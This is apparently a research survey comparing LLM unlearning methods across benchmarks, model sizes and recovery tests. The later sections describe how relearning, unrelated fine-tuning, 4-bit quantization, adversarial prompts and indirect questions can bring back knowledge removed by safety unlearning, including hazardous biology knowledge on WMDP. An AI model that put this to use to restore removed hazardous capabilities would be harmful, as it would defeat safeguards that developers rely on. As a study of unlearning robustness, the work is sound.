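### Facts learned in pre-training

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two sets of real facts that models had learned in pre-training. The first, which the researchers call LPF (Less Prominent Facts), has 100 forget-set questions on five historical topics, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The second is RWKU, where they removed facts about ten famous people at once.

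A language model judged the answers. A fact counted as forgotten only if the unlearned model failed on every paraphrase of the question, both alone and after three examples from the retain set. On LPF, the original model scored 31 percentage points higher under this rule than when each question was asked once. On RWKU, replacing word overlap with the judge alone changed the ranking of the methods.

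The table covers the six methods that appear in both tests. "Forget" and "retain" are the percentages of facts the model still answers. For "quality", a judge compared the model's replies to general prompts with the original model's. A score of 0.50 means neither model did better overall. The RWKU columns use its direct questions.

| | LPF: forget | LPF: retain | LPF: quality | RWKU: forget | RWKU: retain | RWKU: quality |
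|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0 | 60.1 | 0.50 | 78.6 | 60.8 | 0.50 |
| GradAscent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 0.48 | 6.1 | 42.4 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 2.0 | 46.8 | 0.22 | 22.1 | 40.4 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 0.27 | 50.4 | 38.0 | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 50.4 | 0.10 | 42.7 | 45.6 | 0.47 |
| DPO | 32.0 | 54.3 | 0.42 | 42.0 | 24.4 | 0.20 |

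Some of the ranking carries over between LPF and RWKU. On both tasks, GradAscent ruins the model and GradDiff forgets more than NPO, SimNPO and DPO. But NPO and SimNPO change places. NPO leaves 6% of the LPF facts and SimNPO leaves 32%, while on RWKU NPO leaves more. The two are almost level on RWKU's fill-in-the-blank questions, at 55.4% and 54.2%, so the evidence for SimNPO's lead on RWKU is weaker than the evidence for NPO's lead on LPF.

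DPO's utility changes the most between the two benchmarks. On LPF it preserves 90% of the original model's accuracy on retained facts, more than any other method in the table except JensUn, but on RWKU only 40%. Singh and colleagues attribute the generally lower retention on RWKU to a complete mismatch between the retained material used in training and in testing. This can't fully explain DPO's drop of 50 percentage points, because the other usable methods drop by only 9 to 23. "DPO" may also refer to two different training targets, since in the original RWKU experiments it trained models towards fabricated answers instead of refusals.

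JensUn comes first among the usable methods on both benchmarks, but it is the team's own method, and the judge counts gibberish as forgetting. Peleg and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later found that about three-quarters of JensUn's answers on forgotten topics were gibberish. The team also used different models for the two benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B for LPF and Phi-3 Mini for RWKU, so some of the changes in the table may come from the model rather than the material.

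### RMU and NPO across three tasks

RMU and NPO both appear in enough studies to compare across tasks. The next table shows Fan and colleagues' results on hazardous knowledge and the Harry Potter books, and Singh and colleagues' results on LPF, all on a scale of 0 to 100. "Retain" refers to questions about material close to the forget set.

| | Forget: NPO | Forget: RMU | Target | Retain: NPO | Retain: RMU | MMLU: NPO | MMLU: RMU |
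|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 28 | 27 | 25 | – | – | 46 | 60 |
| MUSE Books | 2.1 | 24.4 | 28.9 | 55.3 | 59.6 | – | – |
| LPF | 6.0 | 12.0 | near 0 | 44.8 | 59.1 | 57.6 | 49.6 |

RMU does better than NPO on WMDP, because both methods reach chance and RMU keeps far more general knowledge. RMU also does better on the MUSE books task if the goal is to match a retrained model and the newer runs used the benchmark's standard models. The retrained model scored 28.9 on the task's questions in the original MUSE experiments, which puts RMU 4.5 points from the goal and NPO 26.8 points from it, and RMU retains slightly more. Fan and colleagues instead mark lower scores as better on this task, which makes NPO look like much the stronger forgetter.

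The books are still a weak basis for choosing between the two methods. Lee and colleagues' three NPO variants scored 0.0, 0.0 and 25.0 on the same questions, so the choice of retain loss can change NPO's score by about as much as the gap between NPO and RMU. Their variant with a drift penalty scores slightly closer to the retrained model than RMU does, but it has much lower utility.

On LPF, the MMLU ranking of RMU and NPO is the reverse of the one on WMDP. RMU lowers the original Llama-3.2-3B's score of 59.6 by ten points, and NPO lowers it by two. But RMU keeps nearly all the related historical facts, while NPO loses a quarter of them. A developer unlearning the LPF facts would therefore prefer NPO if they judged utility by MMLU, but RMU if they tested the related facts. On TOFU, NPO also kept far more utility than RMU and forgot slightly more, though it did worse on privacy.

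### Tested and untested explanations

The choice of target fully explains the apparent reversal on the books. No new experiment is needed to confirm this, because the scores stay the same and only their interpretation changes. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) defends the retrained model as the target for copyright cases, arguing that unlearning should remove only what the forget set adds to the data the developer is entitled to use. The fan wiki in MUSE's retain set teaches a model some of the plot of Harry Potter, so a score near zero would mean that unlearning had also removed lawfully held knowledge. This argument fits hazardous material badly, because someone who wants a model to be useless for making a weapon wants the knowledge gone even if permitted sources also teach it.

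A retrained reference can create reversals of its own. GradAscent ruins the model on both corpora, yet its PrivLeak is 5.2 on the news and −25.0 on the books. If a ruined model cannot separate the forget set from the hold-out texts, its AUC is about 0.5. PrivLeak then depends only on the retrained model's AUC, $a$:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{0.5 - a}{a}$$

The published value of 0.47 for the news gives about 6%, close to the measured score. A score of −25% on the books would require $a \approx 0.67$. The hold-out texts for the books probably differ from the forget set for reasons unrelated to training, so the two PrivLeak scores can differ widely for equally broken models.

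The effect of testing facts rather than verbatim text can be seen just as directly, because both MUSE studies applied the two metrics to the same trained models. Why a method does well on one and badly on the other is still unknown. Training against the exact passages might suppress their wording without removing the model's ability to give the same facts in other words. That would explain why NPO with retain training scores 1.2 on verbatim text and 54.6 on facts for the news, but not why it scores zero on both for the books.

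Peleg and colleagues ran a small controlled test of the retain set's effect. When they added closely related questions to the retain set for the Challenger disaster, GradDiff went from far behind NPO on retained facts to about five points ahead.

A similar effect might explain RMU's reversal on MMLU. Its retain set was general encyclopaedia text in the WMDP runs, but questions on a few historical topics on LPF. In each case, RMU seems to preserve knowledge that resembles its retain set. This is plausible because Yang and colleagues showed that RMU without retain data loses MMLU performance entirely, but nobody has yet tested it by running LPF with a broader retain set. Resemblance isn't always enough, though. In the bioS test, the retain set included university majors of the same people whose occupations RMU had to remove, and RMU still lost most of the majors.

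Unlearning also depends on whether a model learned the material in pre-training or later fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues saw fine-tuned knowledge disappear much faster than pre-training knowledge under identical NPO settings. This shows that the best settings depend on where the knowledge came from, but not that the best method does. The source of the knowledge also can't be the only cause of the reversals, because the order changes between the news and the books, both of which experimenters taught to the models, and between LPF and RWKU, where all the facts came from pre-training. A direct test would run several tuned methods on two models, one that learned a set of facts in pre-training and one that learned the same facts through fine-tuning.

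Some reversals may come from how the experiments were set up rather than from the material being unlearned. For the eight settings behind PINT's average, Shkabrii and colleagues tuned RMU's retain weight only on WMDP biology and the news, and tried additional layers only on TOFU. On MUSE they let RMU change a few matrices in three layers, while GradAscent could change the whole model, which may partly explain why GradAscent came out ahead on verbatim news. Even two rankings on WMDP can differ because of what the methods had to preserve. Shkabrii and colleagues used general biology papers and ordinary computing texts as retain data there, whereas Fan and colleagues used Wikitext.

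## The effect of model size

Most comparisons so far have used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, partly because the benchmarks limit the choice of model. MUSE supplies its trained and retrained models only at 7B (7 billion parameters), and *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* notes that WMDP comparisons usually follow the original RMU work in using Zephyr-7B. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) left smaller models out of its MUSE tests because they already did too poorly on the benchmark. Experimenters can teach TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers to a model of any size with little compute, and much of the evidence on size comes from that benchmark.

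Larger models might be harder to make forget, they might lose less of their other abilities, or the ranking of methods might change with size. A study has to compare each unlearned model with a retrained model of the same size to measure forgetting, and with the original model to measure the loss of other abilities. Testing whether the ranking changes requires several methods, each tuned at every size, within one model family, because switching families can itself change the ranking.

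### Forgetting and utility from 0.5B to 7B

In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) tested SimNPO and their own method, MASC, on four sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B). They trained each model on all of TOFU, then used one of the two methods to remove 20 authors.

MASC looks at each token $y_t$ of a forget-set answer and compares its logit with those of the model's $k$ best alternatives, the set $S_k$:

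$$m_t = z_{y_t} - \log\sum_{v\in S_k} e^{z_v}$$

Training lowers this margin where it is too high, while a drift penalty protects the retain set. On TOFU, $k$ is 10, and a margin is too high if the true token has more than 70% of the total probability assigned to it and its ten competing tokens. Training stops once no more than 47.5% of the tokens in a small sample of the forget set exceed that limit, which avoids the need to save and evaluate a series of checkpoints. On Llama-2-7B, MASC finished in 88 seconds, compared with 305 seconds for the fastest of six older methods.

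To study size, the team scored word overlap (ROUGE) on TOFU's original questions and on paraphrased ones, then fitted a power law to the average scores:

$$s(N) = C N^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Before unlearning, $\alpha$ was 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for the paraphrases. Going from 0.5B to 7B therefore roughly doubles the first score and raises the second by about a third. Larger models begin unlearning with more exact text to lose. The first curve can't go on rising, though, because the 7B model is already close to the maximum score of 1.

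The next table gives the exponents after unlearning, with the scores that the fitted curves imply at the two ends of the range.

| | Exponent | Fitted score at 0.5B | Fitted score at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASC, original questions | 0.018 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| MASC, paraphrased questions | −0.041 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| MASC, utility | 0.157 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| SimNPO, original questions | −0.004 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
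| SimNPO, paraphrased questions | 0.019 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO, utility | 0.149 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

On these tests, larger models were no harder to make forget. Forgetting scores varied between model sizes without a clear trend, while utility rose steadily with size for both methods.

MASC's stopping rule partly explains why its scores vary little with model size. If at least 52.5% of the tokens in a ten-token answer meet the probability limit of 0.7, then at least six do, and the probability of the whole answer can't exceed $0.7^6 \approx 0.12$ for a model of any size. SimNPO has no such rule, so its flat scores are better evidence that model size has little effect.

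Models of different sizes may also have forgotten different amounts even when their scores are equal. Before any training on TOFU, the 0.5B model scored 0.20 on the original questions and the 7B model scored 0.43, presumably because the larger model's guesses were worded more like the reference answers. A retrained model's score might also vary with size, but Di Gennaro and colleagues don't report one for each size. A score of 0.38 could therefore be close to the target for one model and well above it for another.

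The utility result has a similar gap, because the team describes larger models as preserving more utility but doesn't give each model's utility before unlearning. The 7B model may simply have started higher. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) shows how this can happen. It applied fourteen methods to the TOFU task that removes 20 authors, using Llama 3 models at 1B, 3B and 8B with original MMLU scores of 0.480, 0.616 and 0.670. With one exception at 8B, every method stayed within 0.02 of the original score at every size. MMLU after unlearning therefore rose with model size, although the loss was almost always negligible. MMLU doesn't measure damage to written answers, so these results don't establish whether larger models lose less overall, but they show that higher utility after unlearning is not evidence of a smaller loss.

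### Facts that survive in another form

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) reaches a less reassuring conclusion about larger models. The researchers trained four GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. The training data also included questions and answers, but for only half of these people. The models still answered questions about the other half with about 80% accuracy, so they could use facts they had seen only in biographies.

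The team then unlearned one attribute at a time, such as a person's employer, training only on questions and answers. They tested the models both by asking the question and by giving them the opening of a biographical sentence to complete with the attribute. After gradient ascent plus ordinary training on retained questions (in effect GradDiff), the models stopped answering the targeted questions but could still complete many of the biographies. The gap between the two tests was wider in larger models. SimNPO gave a similar pattern. Models given refusal training retained even more of the knowledge, with biography completion never falling below 98% of its starting level.

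Differences in tuning may account for part of the trend. Krishnan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 and a retain weight of 20 for the two smaller models, but 0.00008 and 25 for the two larger ones. The larger models therefore had smaller updates and were trained more strongly to keep their old behaviour, either of which could preserve more of the biographies. Comparing the 20M model with the 50M one, or the 124M with the 210M, avoids this problem, but each pair covers a much narrower range of sizes.

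They mainly studied the effect of how often a fact appeared in training. For a third of the people outside the retain group, they repeated the biographies ten times as often, and these people's facts survived unlearning better at every model size. They found the same pattern on OLMo-7B, whose public training data let them count how often two names appeared near each other. "China" and "Beijing" did so about 28 million times, "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" about 44,000 times. Unlearning worked better on the rarer facts. Even when the model no longer gave a common fact in reply to a question, its score on a true-or-false test of that fact stayed above 99% of the original level. This experiment covers only one size, so it can't show a trend, but it shows that the gap between question answering and true-or-false tests is not confined to tiny models.

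The two studies can both be right because they test recall differently. Di Gennaro and colleagues base both of their forgetting scores on questions. If a small and a large model each answered 10% of the targeted questions after unlearning, but the small one completed 50% of the matching biographies and the large one 80%, they would score the same on the Qwen tests. On the GPT-2 tests, the larger model would be shown to have kept more.

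The way the models learned the facts also differs. TOFU teaches them as questions and answers, so unlearning acts on the same text that the model learned from. The GPT-2 models learned the targeted facts from biographies, which the unlearning data left out. The largest GPT-2 model is also less than half the size of the smallest Qwen model. An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching several sizes of Qwen the TOFU facts as biographies, unlearning them through questions, and testing both forms. Until someone runs it, we can safely say that unlearning is no harder in larger models only for the form of question used in training.

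### Whether methods change places

Two small comparisons show no change of order. On the fitted curves for Qwen, SimNPO keeps slightly more utility than MASC at every size from 0.5B to 7B, and MASC scores slightly lower on paraphrased questions. The forgetting curves fit loosely, so only the order on utility deserves much trust. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* reports a combined TOFU score for SimNPO with and without its extra loss:

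| | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.681 | 0.688 | 0.752 |
| SimNPO with the extra loss | 0.731 | 0.785 | 0.797 |

The extra loss helps at all three sizes. It helps most at 3B, where plain SimNPO had left clear traces of the forget set, with an absolute PrivLeak of 61.7. According to the paper, the gain depends on how badly SimNPO was adjusted at each size and has little to do with size itself.

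*Crossing the Margin Cliff* has more methods and does find changes. The exception among its fourteen plain methods is RSNPO, which matched the others on MMLU at 1B and 3B but fell to 0.553 at 8B, the worst score at that size. The larger changes appear after an added calibration step, which is meant to make relearning harder:

| MMLU after calibration | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for reference | 0.480 | 0.616 | 0.670 |
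| RMU | 0.268 | small loss | small loss |
| JensUn | almost no loss | 0.428 | 0.235 |

"Small loss" here means at most 0.037 at 3B and 0.016 at 8B, compared with RMU before calibration. Judged by MMLU, JensUn is the better choice at 1B, where calibrated RMU is close to chance, but calibrated RMU is the better choice at 8B. This is the clearest reversal with size in one model family, but it concerns only the calibration step and one utility test. Without calibration, both methods stayed close to the original model at all three sizes, so the result gives no reason to expect their ranking to reverse in that case.

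Such a collapse could also reflect settings that suit one model size and not another. Wang and colleagues tuned NPO on Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and on Llama-2-7B. On the 1% TOFU task, two values of $\beta$ left enough retained knowledge to pass their test on both models. Extraction strength on paraphrased answers, where lower is better, was lower with $\beta = 0.05$ on Phi-1.5 (0.070 against 0.095) and with $\beta = 0.10$ on Llama-2-7B (0.211 against 0.255). These differences are modest, and the models differ in family as well as size. But a team that tunes at 1B and reuses the settings at 8B may be measuring how well the settings transfer, not how well the method transfers. The SemEval-2025 unlearning competition offers a further check because it scored entries on both a 1B and a 7B model.

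### Above 10 billion parameters

Very little evidence exists for models above 10B parameters, and none of it is a broad ranking of tuned methods at several sizes. Fan and colleagues compared NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, which is only slightly larger than 10B. *UCD* (2025) tested existing baselines on models up to Llama-2-13B. Lizzo and Heck ran seven methods on Mixtral, which has at least 47 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. UNLEARN, FLAT and NPO ranked in the same order on Mixtral as on Llama 3 for forget quality in English.

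*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) applied RMU and NPO to Yi-34B and compared the resulting answers with the original model's on 3,000 prompts from WMDP and MMLU. RMU's answers stayed closer to the original in both wording and meaning. The difference was similar for Zephyr-7B, which responded to hazardous prompts with garbled but partly coherent text after RMU and long runs of punctuation after NPO. RMU was therefore less disruptive at both sizes, but the models come from different families, and similarity to the original model's answers doesn't measure forgetting.

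Memory is one obstacle to larger tests. *UCD* reports that NPO ran out of memory on Llama-2-70B, even with eight H200 GPUs, so it has no NPO score for that model. Ordinary training with the usual optimizer needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.12 terabytes for 70 billion parameters, which is nearly all the memory on those eight GPUs. NPO also needs the original model's probabilities, and keeping a second copy of the weights to compute them takes another 0.14 terabytes. *UCD*'s method avoids the problem by using smaller auxiliary models to adjust the large model's output as it generates text. With 13B auxiliary models, it brought the 70B model close to the retrained model's level of forgetting, with 62% utility compared with about 45% for the retrained model.

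Shkabrii and colleagues used PINT to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3-70B by changing its weights. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, a loss of about 91% of the accuracy above chance. MMLU accuracy fell only from 75.2% to 75.0%. Neither test requires written answers.

They ran no other method at that size, so the result shows that PINT can work on a 70B model, but not that it works better there than an older method would. RMU is the obvious one to try, since it did about as well as PINT on Zephyr-7B in Yang and colleagues' runs. Its training steps should also be faster, since each took 9.2 seconds on Zephyr-7B, compared with 17.9 for PINT. Someone would first have to find out which layers of the larger model RMU should change.

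## Rankings under attempts to recover the knowledge

The rankings so far score each model as the unlearning method left it. Tests of recovery then try to bring the forgotten knowledge back, and they differ in what the tester changes:

- Relearning trains the model further on some of the forget-set material.
- Unrelated fine-tuning trains it on something else, such as arithmetic problems or film reviews. Ordinary users do this all the time, with no intention of recovering anything.
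- Quantization stores the weights at lower precision and involves no training.
- Adversarial prompts leave the weights alone and change only the input.
- Probing looks for the knowledge in the model's internal activations, whatever the model outputs.

Relearning may teach the model the facts again, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) splits the forget set in two. Its test makes the model unlearn both parts, retrains it on one and measures what it knows about the other. If the parts share no facts, a large gain on the second must come mostly from knowledge that unlearning left behind. The paper cites work by Deeb and Roger that found recovery rates above 88% for leading methods.

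### Relearning and unrelated fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues applied both relearning and unrelated fine-tuning to their twelve WMDP models. Both brought hazardous knowledge back, and relearning generally brought back more. Among methods without added protection, the likelihood-reducing ones (GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO) generally resisted relearning better than RMU, RR, ELM and IdkDPO. Unrelated fine-tuning could reverse this order. For example, NPO resisted it less well than RMU on multiple-choice questions.

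The team gives exact figures for Qwen2.5-14B. They show accuracy on the biology questions, so lower is better:

| | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| After relearning | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| After training on arithmetic problems | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| After training on sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| After training on film reviews | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| After quantization | 0.36 | 0.29 |

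For NPO, training on MNLI restored as much accuracy as relearning did. MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another and teaches no virology, so the NPO model must have retained much of the knowledge that seemed to be missing. NPO lowers the scores of all four answer letters together, and training on almost any task may be enough to restore normal answering. RMU's accuracy rose by no more than 0.04 after unrelated fine-tuning but by 0.47 after relearning. On these results, RMU is a much better choice for a developer whose customers will adapt the model to their own tasks. NPO has a smaller advantage under relearning, which restored most of the lost knowledge in both models.

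*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) finds the same order on TOFU. After its longest relearning test, extraction strength was 0.999 for RMU (almost complete recovery), 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP, the paper's own method. The gentlest test recovered little from any of the three, so on its own it would have made them all look robust.

SimNPO does well on private data. *LACUNA* (2026) tested relearning on personal profiles with details such as email addresses and driving-licence numbers. SimNPO and OracleGrad, the paper's strong baseline, leaked the least of the methods compared. The two leaked almost exactly the same profiles, so some profiles may be hard to remove with any method. Recovery was much rarer on a 7B model than on a 1B one, but the paper warns that its relearning test may have been too weak for the larger model.

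Greater resistance in these tests mostly means that the knowledge takes longer to recover. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested RMU, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and NPO+SAM, among others, on WMDP biology. None of them prevented relearning once the testers tuned it well enough. Fan and colleagues used the same relearning setting for every method, so their ranking shows which methods resist relearning at that setting, but not which would resist a determined attempt.

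### Extra training against recovery

Four variants are designed to resist recovery. NPO+SAM seeks weights that can change slightly without undoing the forgetting. NPO+IRM is meant to keep the forgetting stable when the model trains on other tasks. TAR simulates tampering during unlearning, and RMU+LAT disturbs the model's internal activations. Fan and colleagues found that the first three improved resistance to relearning and unrelated fine-tuning, and usually to adversarial prompts. RMU+LAT did not consistently improve on plain RMU. When the team plotted the forget loss around each model's weights, it changed smoothly for TAR and irregularly for RMU+LAT. They infer that LAT protects only against a narrow range of changes.

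Two details weaken the case for the NPO variants. NPO+IRM used the arithmetic set GSM8K during unlearning, and GSM8K is also one of the three sets in the unrelated fine-tuning test, so its result there is little evidence of robustness to unfamiliar tasks. The other two sets avoid this problem. For NPO+SAM, *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that relearning on the MUSE news articles reversed plain NPO's forgetting, but the NPO+SAM model fared worse and collapsed under the same test. Scoring only the forget set could make that collapse look like robustness.

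A model might also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) checks for this by training its models on a new task, sorting news stories by topic. The paper adds a training stage called UMU after unlearning. On WMDP and MUSE, RMU with UMU recovered less of the forgotten material than plain RMU and learned the new task better. On TOFU's smallest task, UMU also reduced recovery for GradDiff, NPO and KLUE. UMU's inventors ran these tests themselves, but the check on new learning would improve any comparison of this kind.

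Few of these comparisons show how much recovery varies between training runs. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* does so for SimNPO on TOFU, scoring recovery from 0 (none) to 1 (a full return to the original model). Over three random seeds, SimNPO scored 0.31 to 0.35 on its own and 0.22 to 0.24 with the paper's extra loss, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

### How weak models come to look robust

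Che and colleagues tested each of their eight WMDP models with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering with the weights or internal activations. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective kind of tampering. The table gives biology accuracy before the attacks and after the most successful attack in each group. The original model scored 0.70.

| | Before | Prompts | Tampering | Share recovered by tampering |
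|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 85% |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 88% |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 102% |

The last column, calculated from the published scores, divides the rise in accuracy by the amount that unlearning had removed:

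$$R = \frac{W' - W}{W_0 - W}$$

where $W_0$ is the original model's accuracy, $W$ the accuracy after unlearning and $W'$ the accuracy after tampering.

The share of removed knowledge that is recovered matters because a method that removed little leaves little to recover. Scores for RMU and RMU+LAT rose by almost the same amount, 0.31 and 0.32, so the two would rank as about equally robust by the size of the rise. But RMU+LAT had removed less knowledge, and 84% of it was recovered, compared with 70% for RMU. Fan and colleagues rank overall robustness by the size of the rise, which favours methods that removed little to begin with. IDK+AP ranks above IdkDPO on this measure, even though it comes last of the twelve methods on forgetting and utility combined.

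Broken generation is a separate problem. TAR comes first in the table by a wide margin, but its conversation score is so low that Che and colleagues call its resistance "unremarkable". Damage alone can't explain that resistance, because the GradDiff model generates text just as badly and still recovered nearly all its lost accuracy. TAR's extra training evidently makes recovery harder, but few developers would accept the damage to the model's writing.

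Damage from unlearning can also make recovery look larger than it is. If unlearning broke a model's general ability to answer questions, further training may repair that ability, which would also raise accuracy on hazardous questions. Running MMLU before and after each recovery test would help distinguish this repair from recovered knowledge. If MMLU accuracy stays level while hazardous accuracy rises, the gain is much more likely to be specific to the forgotten material. Checking the model's written answers would also help.

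The two WMDP studies reached different results for GradDiff. Models unlearned with GradDiff resisted relearning better than those unlearned with RMU in Fan and colleagues' runs, but they recovered more knowledge under Che and colleagues' strongest tampering. Che and colleagues used the highest recovery from several tests of each model, so a method was less likely to do well just because one setting suited it. They did not test NPO or SimNPO, so the claim that those two resist relearning better than RMU still rests on less demanding tests.

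### Quantization

Quantization can undo unlearning because most methods change the weights only slightly. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.08 and 0.08, and unlearning shifts each one by 0.001. At 4-bit precision, each weight rounds to one of 16 values about 0.011 apart, so roughly nine in ten would round to the same value as before. At 8 bits, the 256 values are about 0.0006 apart, so almost all the weights would round to a different value. This fits the results for Llama-2-7B in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), where 8-bit models generally behaved much like the full-precision ones and 4-bit models changed most.

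Fan and colleagues compared NPO and RMU on the Harry Potter books. The scores measure word overlap on factual questions, out of 100:

| | Forget: full precision | Forget: 8-bit | Forget: 4-bit | Retain: full precision | Retain: 8-bit | Retain: 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 48.8 |
| RMU | 24.4 | 24.1 | 8.2 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 25.8 |

Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits raises NPO's score on the forget set from 2.1 to 30.3. Rounding adds no information about the novels, so the model must still have contained the answers. However, the retrained model scored 28.9 in the original MUSE experiments, so some of the recovered answers may be permitted knowledge from the fan wiki, which NPO should never have removed. A test of verbatim passages would better separate knowledge of the novels from knowledge of the wiki, since the wiki does not reproduce the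 books.

RMU seems to forget more when quantized to 4 bits, but its score on retained facts falls by more than half, so quantization has damaged the model. RMU would still get a perfect robustness score if the metric penalized only increases in knowledge of the forgotten facts. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) objects to one-directional scores for this reason and penalizes changes in either direction.

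Quantization barely changed accuracy on WMDP. NPO stayed at 0.28 on the biology questions at every precision, with MMLU at 0.46. At 4 bits, RMU fell from 0.27 to 0.26 on the biology questions and from 0.60 to 0.56 on MMLU. NPO's WMDP run had already removed a lot of the model's general knowledge, which suggests that it changed the weights more, and larger changes survive rounding better.

The intensity of unlearning might also explain two opposite results for GradAscent. In the Llama-2-7B tests, its forgetting remained nearly complete at 4 bits, but it had destroyed much of the model's utility. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used settings that avoided such a collapse, and 4-bit storage then restored 78% to 89% of the answers that GradAscent had removed. NPO did no better in the same tests, with 80% to 87% restored. RMU had a smaller share restored than either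 method on all three models tested, although that share ranged from 18% to 76%.

Newer methods try to preserve forgetting after quantization. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) change only the layers that matter most for forgetting and report better results at low precision on MUSE and TOFU. Di Gennaro and colleagues tested MASC on MUSE at 4 bits. On the news, its score on factual questions rose from 19.4 to 28.8 and its verbatim score from 1.1 to 5.8, but both remain below the retrained model's published levels. On the books, the factual score fell from 30.9 to 25.5 and the verbatim score stayed below 1.

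### Adversarial prompts and indirect questions

In Che and colleagues' tests, adversarial prompts recovered much less knowledge than tampering did. They raised scores by at most 0.02 for RR, PB&J, RepNoise and TAR, compared with 0.08 for RMU and 0.14 for ELM. The same kinds of prompt raised the original model's score from 0.70 to 0.75, so part of RMU's rise may be unrelated to unlearning. In Fan and colleagues' study, ELM also showed almost no resistance to prompts, while IDK+AP barely changed. Methods that reduce likelihood generally resisted prompts better than representation-based ones in that study. The team thinks this may be because the likelihood-reducing methods damaged the models' ability to write.

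The studies disagree about whether robustness to prompts is more closely related to resistance to relearning or to unrelated fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues found a closer match with relearning, and suggest that both prompts and relearning work by reactivating the forgotten domain. Che and colleagues analysed 65 versions of their models and found nearly the opposite. Prompts tended to succeed where unrelated fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and changes to the activations also succeeded, while relearning formed a group of its own.

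The difference may come from how the two analyses treat broken models. Che and colleagues gave less weight to versions with poor utility or little forgetting. Fan and colleagues included several models that write badly, and a broken model can look robust to both prompts and relearning, which would strengthen the correlation between the two kinds of test. Both studies show that a model can pass one test and fail another. RR, for example, had an accuracy of 0.28 under prompts and 0.66 under tampering. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two relearning tests recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt test, so relearning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might recover.

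Qian and colleagues' benchmark, from August 2026, adds questions that approach a forgotten fact indirectly. If a person was a citizen of France, an indirect question might ask on which continent they held citizenship, without mentioning France. The benchmark uses six logical patterns of this kind, including elimination and reasoning back from a negated result. After unlearning, the team tried to recover the answers without further training, by sampling several replies, altering the prompt and quantizing the model. Indirect questions gave higher recovery rates than direct ones in 40 of the 54 comparisons in their results.

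The next table shows each method's highest recovery rate across the three tests and both kinds of question. PALU flattens the probabilities of the most likely tokens at the start of sensitive passages, and AS shifts the model's attention away from important words in the forget set.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALU | 12.9% | 61.6% | 47.3% |
| Task vector | 47.1% | 67.3% | 56.8% |
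| RMU | 76.3% | 35.5% | 42.1% |
| AS | 78.9% | 96.0% | 90.8% |
| NPO | 82.3% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| GradAscent | 88.5% | 84.0% | 95.0% |

Qian and colleagues highlight the contrast between PALU and RMU on Llama. They describe PALU as forgetting well and resisting recovery, but it cut the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks to 49.9% of the original. RMU kept 99.2% of that score but forgot poorly, and much of what it had removed came back. The paper's figures don't fully support this account. They write that PALU removed 93.0% of the target knowledge, but their detailed results give 21.0% on direct questions and no more than 80.6% on any indirect type. RMU's figure for direct questions is almost the same, at 22.0%. The methods differ much more clearly in recovery than in forgetting, and PALU's loss of reasoning ability may account for some of the difference in recovery.

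The order also changes on the Qwen models, where RMU has the lowest recovery rates. But these rates cover only questions that the model could no longer answer after unlearning. On Qwen3-14B, RMU removed 17.7% of the answers to direct questions, compared with 80.4% for PALU. If the figures refer to the same questions, the RMU model could still give roughly 89% of the original answers after the most effective test, compared with about 61% for the PALU model, despite RMU's lower recovery rate.

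### Knowledge in the internal activations

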